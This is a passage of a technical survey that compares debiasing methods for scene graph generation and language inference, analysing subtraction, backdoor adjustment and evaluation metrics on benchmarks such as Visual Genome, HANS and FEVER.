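The table compares the methods by recall@100 and mean recall@100, in percent. All rows except BGNN use MOTIFS. The figures come from several papers, whose plain MOTIFS results differ by up to about two points. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two from-scratch figures.

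| Method | Given objects: recall | Mean recall | From scratch: recall | Mean recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.0 | 16.2 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| Resampling | 66.7 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| Subtraction | 51.4 | 29.1 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| DLFE | 54.2 | 28.8 | 29.4 | 13.8 | 18.8 |
| NICE | 57.2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| BGNN | 61.3 | 32.9 | 35.8 | 12.6 | 18.6 |
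| IETrans | 56.7 | 33.6 | 30.6 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| IETrans with reweighting | 50.5 | 39.1 | 27.2 | 18.0 | 21.7 |

When models are trained from scratch, ordinary resampling matches the subtraction on mean recall, and its recall is 15 points higher. The other methods beat the subtraction on both measures. Finding rarer relations in badly labelled data therefore doesn't require a large loss of recall. The comparison leaves out unseen triplets, on which the subtraction clearly beat resampling.

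Zhang, Yao and colleagues also built a version of Visual Genome with 1,807 relations. On it, the subtraction raised the average accuracy per relation only from 0.61% to 0.62%, and the number of relations that the network got right at least once fell from 47 to 45. When IETrans relabeled 10% of the vague examples, the network got 202 relations right at least once, and when it relabeled 90%, the network got 467. Overall accuracy fell from 59.6% for the plain network to 56.7% with 10% relabeled and 27.4% with 90% relabeled.

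### Mean recall without looking at the relation

Mean recall can rise without any better use of the image, especially through relations that occur with few kinds of object pair. In the training data for the standard benchmark, "flying in" links only two kinds of pair, kites with snow and planes with planes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Unbiased Scene Graph Generation* gave a trained MOTIFS network the correct objects and replaced its prediction for every such pair with "flying in". Mean recall@100 rose from 17.2% to 18.4%. Doing the same for the six relations with the fewest kinds of pair raised it to 22.9%.

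Li and colleagues then dropped the network's relation scores altogether. Their baseline asks how typical the two objects are for each relation, instead of which relation is most typical for the two objects. "Car" is a common subject of "parked on", for example, although the commonest relation between a car and a street is "on". By Bayes' rule,

p(object | relation) ∝ p(relation | object) / p(relation)

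so the baseline is the frequency prior with each relation's overall frequency divided out. With given objects it scored 33.9% on mean recall@100, and the subtraction scored 28.7% in the same tests. From scratch the scores were 13.9% and 11.0%. The baseline's ordinary recall with given objects was only 19.4%, so it is a poor system, but mean recall ranks it above the subtraction. Adding the same prior to the MOTIFS scores gave 34.0% mean recall and 58.2% recall, better than the subtraction on both.

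Li and colleagues proposed a measure that is harder to inflate. It ranks the predictions for each relation separately, so that "on" and "standing on" do not compete, and gives more weight to relations that occur between many kinds of object. On this measure, counting the top 50 predictions per relation, the prior-only baseline scored 31.4%, hardly more than plain MOTIFS at 31.0%. The subtraction scored 37.7%, close to reweighting at 38.1% and NICE at 37.8%. Its lead over the prior-only baseline is the best evidence in the paper that the subtraction uses the image for more than a frequency correction, though it did no better than reweighting or NICE.

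### Choosing a measure

One network can produce many combinations of recall and mean recall. *Iterative Scene Graph Generation* (2022) points out that papers seldom report this trade-off, which makes their methods hard to compare, and proposes the harmonic mean of the two as a remedy. *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) controls the trade-off with a single parameter that adjusts the logits at test time, without retraining. Increasing it raises mean recall but lowers recall. A comparison at one setting is therefore not very informative unless the other methods can be adjusted in the same way.

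The harmonic mean has limits too, because a recall of 60% with a mean recall of 20% gives 30%, and so does the reverse. *Leveraging Predicate and Triplet Learning for Scene Graph Generation* (2024) makes the same objection and favors judging each measure by the practical need it serves. *Generalized Unbiased Scene Graph Generation* (2023) proposes mean context recall, which computes each relation's recall separately for every combination of objects before averaging. A system could then no longer do well on "parked on" by learning only about cars and streets.

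None of these averages corrects for flaws in the labels. Recall in any form requires an exact match with the annotation, so a synonym counts as a miss, as *SPAN* (2023) notes. The datasets also contain no negative labels, as *Haystack* (2023) points out, so a system that predicts "flying in" everywhere is penalized only when those predictions displace correct ones. *Revisiting Scene Graph Generation from the Perspective of Detector-Conditioned Reachability* (2026) still used recall, mean recall and their harmonic mean as its measures on Visual Genome.

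### Large vision-language models

Skewed labels also affect recent systems in which a large vision-language model writes the whole scene graph as text. In *SGG-R3*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to list the kinds of object in an image, locate each object, and then name the relations. They used two corrections, neither of them causal. First, a larger model from the same family proposed extra relations for the training images, and they kept those similar in meaning to an annotated one. Then, in a reinforcement learning stage, they gave a higher reward for rarer relations and a partial reward for near-synonyms.

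The table gives recall@100 from scratch on Visual Genome, in percent.

| Training | Recall | Mean recall | Zero-shot recall | Frequent relations | Middle | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| With added relations | 17.7 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 18.7 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, plain recall reward | 34.6 | 13.9 | 5.0 | 35.6 | 15.1 | 7.2 |
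| Then reinforcement learning, their reward | 36.0 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 37.0 | 15.6 | 8.1 |

The added relations more than tripled mean recall and also raised ordinary recall. Reinforcement learning with a plain reward contributed far more than the special reward, which added about a point on each measure. The experiment does not separate the effect of the special reward's frequency weighting from that of its treatment of synonyms.

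Size alone does not solve the task, since OwSGG, a 2025 system with 72 billion parameters, reached 3.2% recall and 3.4% mean recall in the same comparison. Smaller classifiers built for scene graphs still have the highest mean recall, up to 17.6%, but the trained language model finds more unseen triplets, at 6.1% compared with at most 5.8% for the classifiers. Feng and colleagues attribute the language model's lower mean recall to the fact that it mentions only some pairs of objects, while a classifier scores every pair. They also accept that some of the relations they added are false, and that the quality of these labels limits what the model can learn.

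## Subtraction in language understanding, and what its gains consist of

In language tasks, researchers can give a bias-only model just the hypothesis, just the claim, or a few numbers measuring how far two sentences overlap, so they do not have to decide how to represent a missing image. Four methods subtract the output of such a model, or of the main model on masked text, at test time. As with scene graphs, the gains could come from better use of the evidence or from giving the usual answer less often.

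### What each method subtracts

CICR, the method in *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, follows the design of CF-VQA. One branch of the network reads only the hypothesis (in fact verification, only the claim), and SUM fusion combines its scores with those of the full model. At test time, CICR subtracts the network's score when only this branch has a real input.

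Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues use a much simpler bias-only model, a logistic regression. For language inference it has three inputs: whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, whether it is a complete phrase of the premise, and what share of the words overlap. With P_m for the main model's output, P_b for the bias-only model's output, and u and c for constants, their two scores for a label are:

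Fused subtraction: log σ(P_b + P_m) − log σ(P_b + u)

Weighted subtraction: P_m − c · P_b

The logistic regression takes a negligible time to train and can then correct a model that someone else trained and hosts.

The table applies both scores to the premise "The nurse near the singer walked" and the hypothesis "The singer walked". It uses invented probabilities, with c = 0.5 and u = 1/3.

| Label | Main model | Bias-only model | Fused subtraction | Weighted subtraction |
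|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

The weighted subtraction gives the right label, "neutral". The fused subtraction keeps "entailment", because the bias-only output appears in both of its terms and largely cancels. The weighted subtraction changes the main model's answer only if c times the bias-only model's lead for that answer exceeds the main model's lead. Here 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325, which exceeds 0.15. If the main model had given "entailment" 0.95, the answer would have remained "entailment".

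CORSAIR, Qian and colleagues' document classification method, subtracts its own scores for fully masked and partly masked versions of a document from its scores for the original, instead of using a separate bias-only model. In practice, it represents the fully masked document by the average feature of the training documents, so the scores for that version are the same for every document. Subtracting them gives each category a fixed offset, as in logit adjustment. For the partly masked version, a summarisation tool identifies about 62% of the words as main content to mask, leaving function words and some adjectives visible. This is a crude way to find misleading words, since an adjective in a hotel review may be the best evidence of its sentiment.

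CLEVER, the method in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), uses two full-sized networks. It trains one BERT on claims with their evidence and another, independently, on claims alone. It then subtracts the claim-only model's probabilities, with a weight α, from those of the claim-and-evidence model. In one example, a claim about the electric chair agrees with the evidence on three states but differs on a fourth. The claim-and-evidence model gives "supports" a probability of 0.89, and the claim-only model gives it 0.98. The differences are −0.09 for "supports" and +0.09 for "refutes", so CLEVER correctly answers "refutes".

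Xu and colleagues train with only these two labels. With two labels and α = 1, as in this example, CLEVER answers "supports" exactly when that label's probability given the claim and evidence, p, is greater than its probability given the claim alone, q. Dividing by the prior once gives the same answer, because p / q is greater than (1 − p) / (1 − q) exactly when p is greater than q. CLEVER is therefore the best rule for data in which the claim does not predict the label. On data like FEVER's own, "refutes" would be wrong for 89% of such claims if the 0.89 is accurate.

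### Fewer answers of "entailment"

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues applied both subtractions to BERT models trained on MultiNLI in four ways. The table gives percent accuracy on HANS, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | No subtraction | Fused subtraction | Weighted subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.55 | 66.66 | 68.08 |
| Reweighting | 66.96 | 68.18 | 69.47 |
| Confidence regularization | 66.32 | 68.23 | 70.99 |
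| Product of experts | 69.86 | 70.94 | 72.24 |

Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.9% and 85.1% in all twelve cases. The weighted subtraction alone gains 2.5 points, the product of experts alone gains 4.3, and the two together gain 6.7, nearly the sum of the separate gains. Training against a bias-only model therefore gains more than subtracting one.

HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs. Ordinary BERT is right on 98.9% of the entailed pairs and 32.2% of the non-entailed pairs. The product of experts with weighted subtraction is right on 95.7% and 48.8%. The improvement thus comes from answering "entailment" less often, which slightly lowers accuracy on the entailed pairs.

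The logistic regression cannot distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs on HANS. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so the three inputs are nearly the same for all pairs built around one shortcut. The subtraction therefore lowers the "entailment" score by about the same amount for all of these pairs. This raises accuracy only where the main model already scores entailed pairs higher than non-entailed ones but has its threshold in the wrong place.

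The results for individual sentence types fit this explanation. For premises such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", with the hypothesis "The senators ran", accuracy rose from 25.3% for ordinary BERT to 80.0% for the combined method. For premises such as "The artist believed the scientists slept", with the hypothesis "The artist believed the scientists", it rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. The second type of premise also misleads human readers, because the last word changes the meaning that the first five suggest.

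Gao, Dou and colleagues (*CausalAPM*, 2023) show the same kind of shift on PAWS, where shared words suggest that two questions are paraphrases. They compare published debiasing methods with their own, which separates word-overlap information from the rest of the representation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
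| Ordinary BERT | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Reweighting | 49.7 | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| Product of experts | 50.3 | 61.2 | 55.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |
| CausalAPM | 79.1 | 31.3 | 55.2 |

Reweighting scores almost exactly 50% on both kinds of pair, which is what random guessing would score. Learned-mixin is the only method whose mean is more than three points above ordinary BERT's. The other methods mostly get more non-paraphrases right but fewer paraphrases.

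### The cost on ordinary data

The weighted subtraction has larger effects, good and bad, on fact verification and paraphrase identification. The table gives results from Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues without and with it. The FEVER columns show accuracy, and the QQP and PAWS columns show macro-F1, which weights both labels equally. FEVER and QQP use separate models.

| Training method | FEVER development set | FEVER-Symmetric v1 | QQP | PAWS |
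|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.25 → 86.47 | 57.41 → 58.02 | 94.03 → 93.81 | 31.34 → 35.12 |
| Reweighting | 82.53 → 81.50 | 60.73 → 61.37 | 93.10 → 92.77 | 44.16 → 49.36 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.38 → 80.74 | 60.08 → 61.59 | 92.73 → 91.51 | 32.69 → 58.50 |
| Product of experts | 85.45 → 84.98 | 60.92 → 61.70 | 93.23 → 92.81 | 43.97 → 50.70 |

Confidence regularization with subtraction gives the best PAWS result, gaining almost 26 points while losing 1.2 on QQP. A system that guesses without reading the sentences cannot exceed 50% macro-F1, whatever the mix of labels, so a score of 58.50% requires some ability to tell the pairs apart. On FEVER the same combination loses 5.6 points on ordinary data and gains 1.5 on the challenge set. Subtraction probably has such a large effect here because confidence regularization trains the model to be less certain. The margin between the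 model's top answer and the others is then smaller, so subtraction changes more of its answers.

The constant c limits the damage from subtraction. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues set it on ordinary validation data, not the challenge sets, by matching the bias-only model's predictions to the main model's. Subtracting without c raised ordinary BERT's accuracy further, from 68.08% to 70.46% on HANS and from 35.12% to 44.44% on PAWS, but for the product of experts it lowered accuracy on FEVER's development set from 84.98% to 79.49%. Choosing c by its challenge-set score would usually remove more of the prior and lead to a larger reported gain.

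In the same paper, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues did use the challenge set, HANS, to choose their reweighting baseline. They compared three ways to reweight training examples, which scored 65.3%, 65.5% and 66.96% on HANS, and adopted the best. This is mild tuning on the test data, and it favours the baseline, not their own method.

### How much of the gain is the subtraction

CICR combines its subtraction with backdoor adjustment, which averages over a stored set of confounder values during training. The paper's ablation with SUM fusion isolates the effect of the subtraction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

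| Test set | Ordinary BERT | CICR without subtraction | Full CICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 80.53 | 83.42 | 85.83 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 56.49 | 67.52 | 71.44 |

On SNLI-hard, the subtraction adds 2.4 of the 5.3 points gained, a little under half. On FEVER-Symmetric, it adds 3.9 of 15 points, about a quarter. (The paper misprints one gain in this ablation as 12.24 points instead of 11.24.) Similarly, about 62% of CF-VQA's gain on VQA-CP v2 came before any subtraction.

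CORSAIR's gains are largest for weak classifiers. Qian and colleagues tested it on eleven datasets, from political news to products in 143 categories, using ordinary test data and no challenge set. Average macro-F1 rose from 30.1% to 35.3% for a convolutional network, but only from 68.6% to 69.8% for RoBERTa. One dataset of economic news accounts for more than half of RoBERTa's gain, and RoBERTa's score fell on two of the smaller datasets.

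These gains depend on tuning two weights, one for each masked version. Qian and colleagues search between −2 and 2 for the values that give the highest macro-F1 on validation data. A negative weight adds the supposed bias instead of subtracting it. For a classifier that already balances its training data, macro-F1 was 45.34% with no subtraction, 46.67% with both terms and tuned weights, 43.97% with both terms but no tuning, and 40.82% with the keyword term alone.

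Qian and colleagues also trained a classifier on the subtracted scores, but it performed no better than one trained in the ordinary way. This is expected, because the loss is low for any scores that fit the training labels, so the network can learn to add back whatever the formula subtracts. A product of experts avoids this problem by combining the models during training and dropping the bias-only model at test time.

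### Test sets that reward the opposite answer

In its main comparison, CLEVER beats the product of experts on all three test sets, two of them by a wide margin. The table gives the accuracy of BERT models in percent. The calibrated version of the product of experts rescales the bias-only probabilities to make them more accurate.

| Method | FEVER-Symmetric | FEVER-Hard | FEVER-Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
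| Ordinary BERT | 72.08 | 78.05 | 61.93 |
| Product of experts | 76.43 | 80.51 | 67.21 |
| Product of experts, calibrated | 78.55 | 82.31 | 66.98 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 90.17 | 68.34 |

These accuracies are not comparable with those of CICR or Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, whose models can also answer "not enough info". Xu and colleagues removed that label from the training data because the test sets do not use it. Without it, ordinary BERT scores about 15 points higher on FEVER-Symmetric.

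FEVER-Hard contains the claims in FEVER's development set that a claim-only model gets wrong. With two labels, a rule that reversed this model's answers would score 100% without reading any evidence. Subtracting a claim-only model's output pushes predictions toward the reversed answers, so a gain on FEVER-Hard does not show better use of the evidence.

FEVER-Symmetric has a weaker form of the same problem. Schuster and colleagues built the set from 239 original pairs and added 717 new ones, but Xu and colleagues use only the added pairs. In these, each rewritten claim occurs once with each label, but each original claim occurs only once, with the opposite of its FEVER label. The claim-only model is right on about 80% of FEVER's development claims. If that also holds for the 239 original claims, reversing its answers would score about 60% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 50% for guessing.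 CLEVER scores far higher, at 84.73%, so most of its score must come from the evidence, but the test favours methods that over-correct.

On FEVER-Adversarial, CLEVER's lead over the product of experts is about one point, which is less than the variation between runs of the product of experts. Xu and colleagues do not give a value for α, and their comparison leaves out accuracy on the ordinary development set, where any loss in accuracy from dividing out the prior would appear. They identify claims with no misleading pattern as a likely source of errors, because the claim-only output for these claims is not a bias and subtracting it removes useful information.

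*Causal Walk* (2024) argues that methods like CLEVER handle only shallow patterns, such as the link between negation words and "refutes", and cannot deal with biases spread over several pieces of evidence. Xu and colleagues did test CLEVER on claims that need evidence from several passages, and it beat the best competing method by about 7 points. However, they again used only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong.

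### What training against a bias-only model changes

Test-time subtraction leaves the network unchanged. Training against a bias-only model changes the network but does not remove information about the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov could detect word overlap more easily in debiased models than in ordinary ones.

Besides the accuracy of the classifier that detects the overlap, they measured compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the answers (overlap or no overlap) without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A value of 1 means the representation does not help. For overlap in MultiNLI, compression was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary training on MultiNLI and between 3.6 and 4.9 for eight debiased versions. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the exponent γ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 raised compression further.

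They also compared how much each method improved challenge-set accuracy with how much it raised compression. The correlation was positive for six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. It was −0.26 for negation words in MultiNLI, where some methods raised compression without improving accuracy. Each correlation was computed from only six to eight models, so the individual values are uncertain. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of focal loss improved accuracy on HANS even though compression for overlap fell slightly.

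A cue that is easy to detect in a debiased model is not necessarily a fault. A main model that must cancel the bias-only model's prediction needs to represent the cue, and Joshi and colleagues argue that word overlap and negation are necessary for the right answer in any case. Debiasing made the cue much easier to detect, but when Mendelson and Belinkov tested for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and length, they found only slight differences between debiased and ordinary models. They warn that making a cue easier to detect would matter for social biases, where the aim may be to remove the information itself.

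### Differences between runs

Scores on HANS vary so much between training runs that small gains are hard to interpret. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. On MultiNLI every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed on average on 93.1% of the labels. On the non-entailed HANS pairs for the lexical overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

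These lexical overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a swing from 5% to 55% on them moves the overall score by about 8 points, more than the 6.7 points that the product of experts and the weighted subtraction together gained over ordinary BERT. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many equally good minima and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supported this, reporting that the runs that do well on these pairs and the runs that do badly lie in separate regions of the loss surface.

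Differences between research groups are even larger. The table gives accuracy in percent on the same HANS pairs, with standard deviations where the papers report them. The papers use different bias-only models, which are listed in the last column.

| Source | Runs | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK* (2026) | 3 | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 54.3 ± 18.9 |
| McCoy and colleagues | 100 | 28 ± 12 | – |
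| Mendelson and Belinkov | 5 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues | 5 | 71.0 | 75.7 |

The ordinary BERT of Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues scores higher than the other two products of experts in the table, and its average exceeds the best of the 100 runs. The papers' training settings must differ in some way that affects HANS scores, although accuracy on MultiNLI is about the same. A debiasing method therefore has to be compared with a baseline from the same code, and a gain copied from one paper into another's table means little. The gain also depends on the baseline. The product of experts adds 45 points in *UNMASK* and 5 in Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues' work.

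Researchers can score the same trained model with and without test-time subtraction, so differences between training runs largely cancel. Its gains of 1 to 3 points on ordinary BERT are therefore more trustworthy than gains of the same size from a new training method.

### Newer models without debiasing

Larger pretrained models do better on HANS without any debiasing. Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues downloaded a RoBERTa-large already trained on MultiNLI, and it scored 73.13% on HANS, higher than any debiased BERT in their main comparison. The weighted subtraction raised its score to 75.07% without changing its MultiNLI accuracy. It also raised the score of a downloaded BART-large from 71.36% to 73.71%.

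HANS remains difficult for models trained on MultiNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Since half of the pairs are entailed, their accuracy cannot have exceeded about 55%. Adding a graph of each sentence's meaning, which records who did what to whom, lowered the share of "entailment" answers to about 87%. Giving the models only the graph, without the sentence, raised it to 98.3%, so the graph alone made the shortcut worse. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) also uses HANS to look for weaknesses in a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

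Recent large language models can do language inference from a prompt, without being trained for it on MultiNLI. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested how much three of them rely on sentence content by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs. The table gives accuracy on the intact text and the share of above-chance performance that remained without nouns. ANLI is a dataset of examples written to fool earlier models.

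| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |

A pair of sentences with the nouns removed rarely contains enough information to settle the answer, yet the models keep between a third and just over half of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI. They could be using cues such as negation, memorized training examples, or guesses at the missing words. On ANLI, which has fewer easy cues, they keep only about a quarter.

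Deleting the nouns also exposes the models' own prior, a general preference for some answers over others. Without nouns, the share of MultiNLI pairs to which GPT-4o gives its most frequent answer rises from 38% to 65%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps only 22% of its above-chance performance in raw accuracy but 49% after a correction for its prior, so more than half of what it retains shows up only after the correction.

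## Averaging over a confounder

Unlike test-time subtraction, which treats bias as a path through the network, backdoor adjustment attributes bias to a hidden common cause in the data, such as a crowd worker's habits, that affects both the text and its label. The method averages predictions over the values of that cause, which is difficult because researchers usually have no record of it.

### The backdoor formula with two kinds of worker

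For an input x, a label y and a confounder u, the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

Ordinary training estimates the same sum with P(u | x) in place of P(u). As an example with invented numbers, suppose that workers write and label sentence pairs, and some are blunt, meaning that they like both negations and contradictions.

| | Blunt workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs | 30% | 70% |
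| Their pairs that contain a negation | 70% | 10% |
| Contradictions among their pairs with a negation | 90% | 40% |
| Contradictions among their pairs without one | 80% | 30% |

Blunt workers write 0.21 of the 0.28 of pairs that contain a negation, or 75%. The two formulas then give

P(contradiction | negation) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.775

P(contradiction | do(negation)) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55

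For pairs without a negation, the results are 0.36 and 0.45. A negation therefore appears to raise the probability of a contradiction by 41 percentage points, but the adjusted difference is 10 points, the same as within each group of workers.

The adjusted probability is the best prediction for test data in which both kinds of worker use negations equally often. If the workers behave as they did in training, 0.775 is the better prediction. Unlike dividing by a prior, adjustment changes the mix of workers behind each kind of text and does not aim to make the labels equally likely.

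### A dictionary in place of the confounder

The calculation above requires knowing which kind of worker wrote each pair. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way around this that has been widely copied in computer vision. It trains a network to predict from one object in an image which other objects surround it. In ordinary training, the features of a toilet come to resemble those of the sink that is usually next to it. The adjustment instead weights every other kind of object by its overall frequency, whether or not it appears in the image.

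They approximate the formula in three steps:

1. Build a dictionary of stand-ins for the confounder. It holds one vector for each of the 80 object categories in MS-COCO, a large image collection. Each vector is the average feature of that category and stays fixed during training.
2. Move the average inside the softmax, so that the network runs once instead of once per entry:

   Σ_u P(u) · softmax(f(x, u)) ≈ softmax(Σ_u P(u) · f(x, u))

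3. Make the logits linear, f(x, u) = W₁x + W₂g(u), so that only the average of g(u) is needed. An attention layer computes it by giving each entry a weight that depends on the region whose label the network has to predict. Wang and colleagues multiply these weights by the counted frequencies P(u).

The approximation in step 2 is called the normalised weighted geometric mean, because averaging logits amounts to taking a geometric mean of the probabilities. In the worker example, the log-odds of a contradiction given a negation are 2.20 for blunt workers and −0.41 for the others. Averaging them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.37, or a probability of 0.59, compared with the exact value of 0.55. Input-dependent weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a probability of 0.82. Moving the average inside the softmax therefore changes the probability by only 4 percentage points here, while using input-dependent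 weights undoes the adjustment.

### What the attention weights estimate

If the dictionary method uses the true P(u) as its weights, as the formula requires, and g depends only on u, then the term W₂ Σ_u P(u) g(u) is the same for every input. It adds a fixed offset to each label's logit, which an ordinary network can learn anyway. If the weights depend on the input, the term can do more, but the weights then estimate P(u | x), which the adjustment was supposed to remove.

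An ablation by Wang and colleagues fits this argument. They added their features to a strong visual question answering model and a strong image captioning model. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA v2 and the CIDEr-D score for captioning, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Added features | VQA v2 | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 128.4 |
| Trained to predict surroundings, no adjustment | 67.4 | 128.6 |
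| Adjusted, counted frequencies only | 67.2 | 128.9 |
| Adjusted, with attention | 67.7 | 131.6 |
| Adjusted, random dictionary | 66.9 | 127.5 |

The version closest to the formula, which uses only counted frequencies, performs about as well as no adjustment, and the improvement comes with attention. Attention fails with a random dictionary, which suggests that the content of the entries matters, but not that they represent a confounder. The test data also have the same statistics as the training data, so these tests cannot show whether a model has stopped relying on a spurious correlation.

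Wang and colleagues recognise the danger elsewhere in their paper, where they advise against feeding their features into models that use self-attention at an early stage, because self-attention implicitly applies P(Y | X).

The training loss is a further problem. A real backdoor adjustment first learns P(y | x, u) from examples whose u is known, then averages over u. The dictionary methods instead train the averaged formula directly on the labels as they occur in the data. Whatever formula the network contains, cross-entropy is lowest when its output equals P(y | x), which is 0.775 in the example. The dictionary can still influence what a network of limited capacity learns, but the loss does not push the output towards 0.55.

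### CICR's three entries

CICR, from *Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning*, applies this design to language inference. Its dictionary has one entry for each of the three labels, and an attention mechanism weights the entries according to the hypothesis h.

The weights therefore estimate P(u | h), while the formula uses P(u). In SNLI the three labels are about equally common, so P(u) would be about one third for each entry and the average would be the same vector for every hypothesis. Since the entries stand for labels, weights that depend on the hypothesis can amount to a guess at the label from the hypothesis alone, which is the bias the method is meant to remove. The entries do not include the annotator's preference, which is the supposed confounder.

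CICR also applies the adjustment to the hypothesis-only branch, whose scores it subtracts at test time. If the adjustment worked perfectly, this branch would contain only the hypothesis's own contribution to the label, so the subtraction would remove a legitimate effect and leave any bias in the other branch untouched. If the adjustment does not work, the branch is still a bias-only model, with an extra layer that may help it fit the prior. Subtracting its scores can then reduce bias, but the adjustment has not removed any confounding.

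On SNLI-hard, the adjustment raised accuracy from 84.33% to 85.83%. Ordinary BERT scored 80.53%, so the adjustment accounts for 1.5 of the 5.3 points gained over it. An extra layer that makes the bias-only branch more accurate could explain an improvement of this size.

### Dictionaries in recent vision models

*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines backdoor adjustment with an instrumental variable for medical visual question answering. Its confounders include imaging protocols and habits of phrasing, which might lead a model to answer "pneumonia" for any chest X-ray. The method stores visual and textual confounders in a dictionary and uses attention to compute the average over them for each image and question. The paper calls the attention scores a learnable estimate of the marginal probabilities P(c), but the scores depend on the image and question, so the objection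 to CICR applies here too. The derivation also assumes that visual and textual confounders are independent, although the introduction argues that they are entangled.

An instrumental variable affects the input but is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the answer only through the input. A standard example is a coin toss that decides which patients are offered a drug. Xu, Li and colleagues learn such a variable from the data by training it to be informative about the combined image and question features but not about a learned confounder or the answer. However, a valid instrument should be informative about the answer, because it affects the input, which affects the answer. A variable unrelated to the learned confounder may also still be related to the real one. Xu, Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four medical datasets, especially out of distribution.

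Other recent papers vary the dictionary:

- *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025) stores pairs of objects and actions, such as "knife" and "cut", and weights them by their counted frequency. This follows the formula more closely, but the method also assumes that the scores for the query and the confounder simply add up, so the average contributes the same amount for every query.
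- *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) uses a dictionary of answers. Because these are text, the model might ignore the image, so the method adds negative examples and a penalty that pushes it towards the right visual content.
- *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) brings the averaged category features and the softmax approximation into a multimodal language model, to stop it from reporting a table because it has seen a chair.

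For scene graphs, the closest recent counterpart is the causal adjustment module of Liu and colleagues, but it learns corrections to the logits from the training statistics instead of averaging over a confounder. It therefore belongs with logit adjustment, despite its causal graph. The graph includes how often objects occur together because two of the most common objects, such as "man" and "tree", may not form one of the most common pairs.

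### Finding the confounder by splitting the data

Yu and colleagues do without a dictionary. Their method, BAI (bottom-up automatic intervention), searches for unknown confounders by dividing the training data into groups, called environments:

1. Train BERT in the ordinary way and freeze it as a reference model.
2. Assign the training examples to five environments so that the reference model behaves as differently as possible across them. The measure is how much the loss in each environment would change if all the model's logits were scaled slightly up or down. This is zero where the model's confidence is about right, and large where it is far too confident or not confident enough. Make a second division into two environments in the same way.
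3. Train a new BERT with a separate classifier for each of the five environments, and add a penalty on the variance of the classifiers' weights. The penalty pushes the model towards features that support the same classifier everywhere.
4. Freeze this model, add two classifiers for the coarser division, and train only these, with the penalty now covering all seven.
5. At test time, use the average of the seven classifiers.

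The table gives accuracy in percent. EIIL is an earlier method from computer vision that also learns environments and inspired BAI.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Product of experts, known bias | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 | 88.8 | 58.1 |
| EIIL | 83.9 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 68.1 | 87.9 | 57.3 |
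| BAI | 82.3 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 65.0 |

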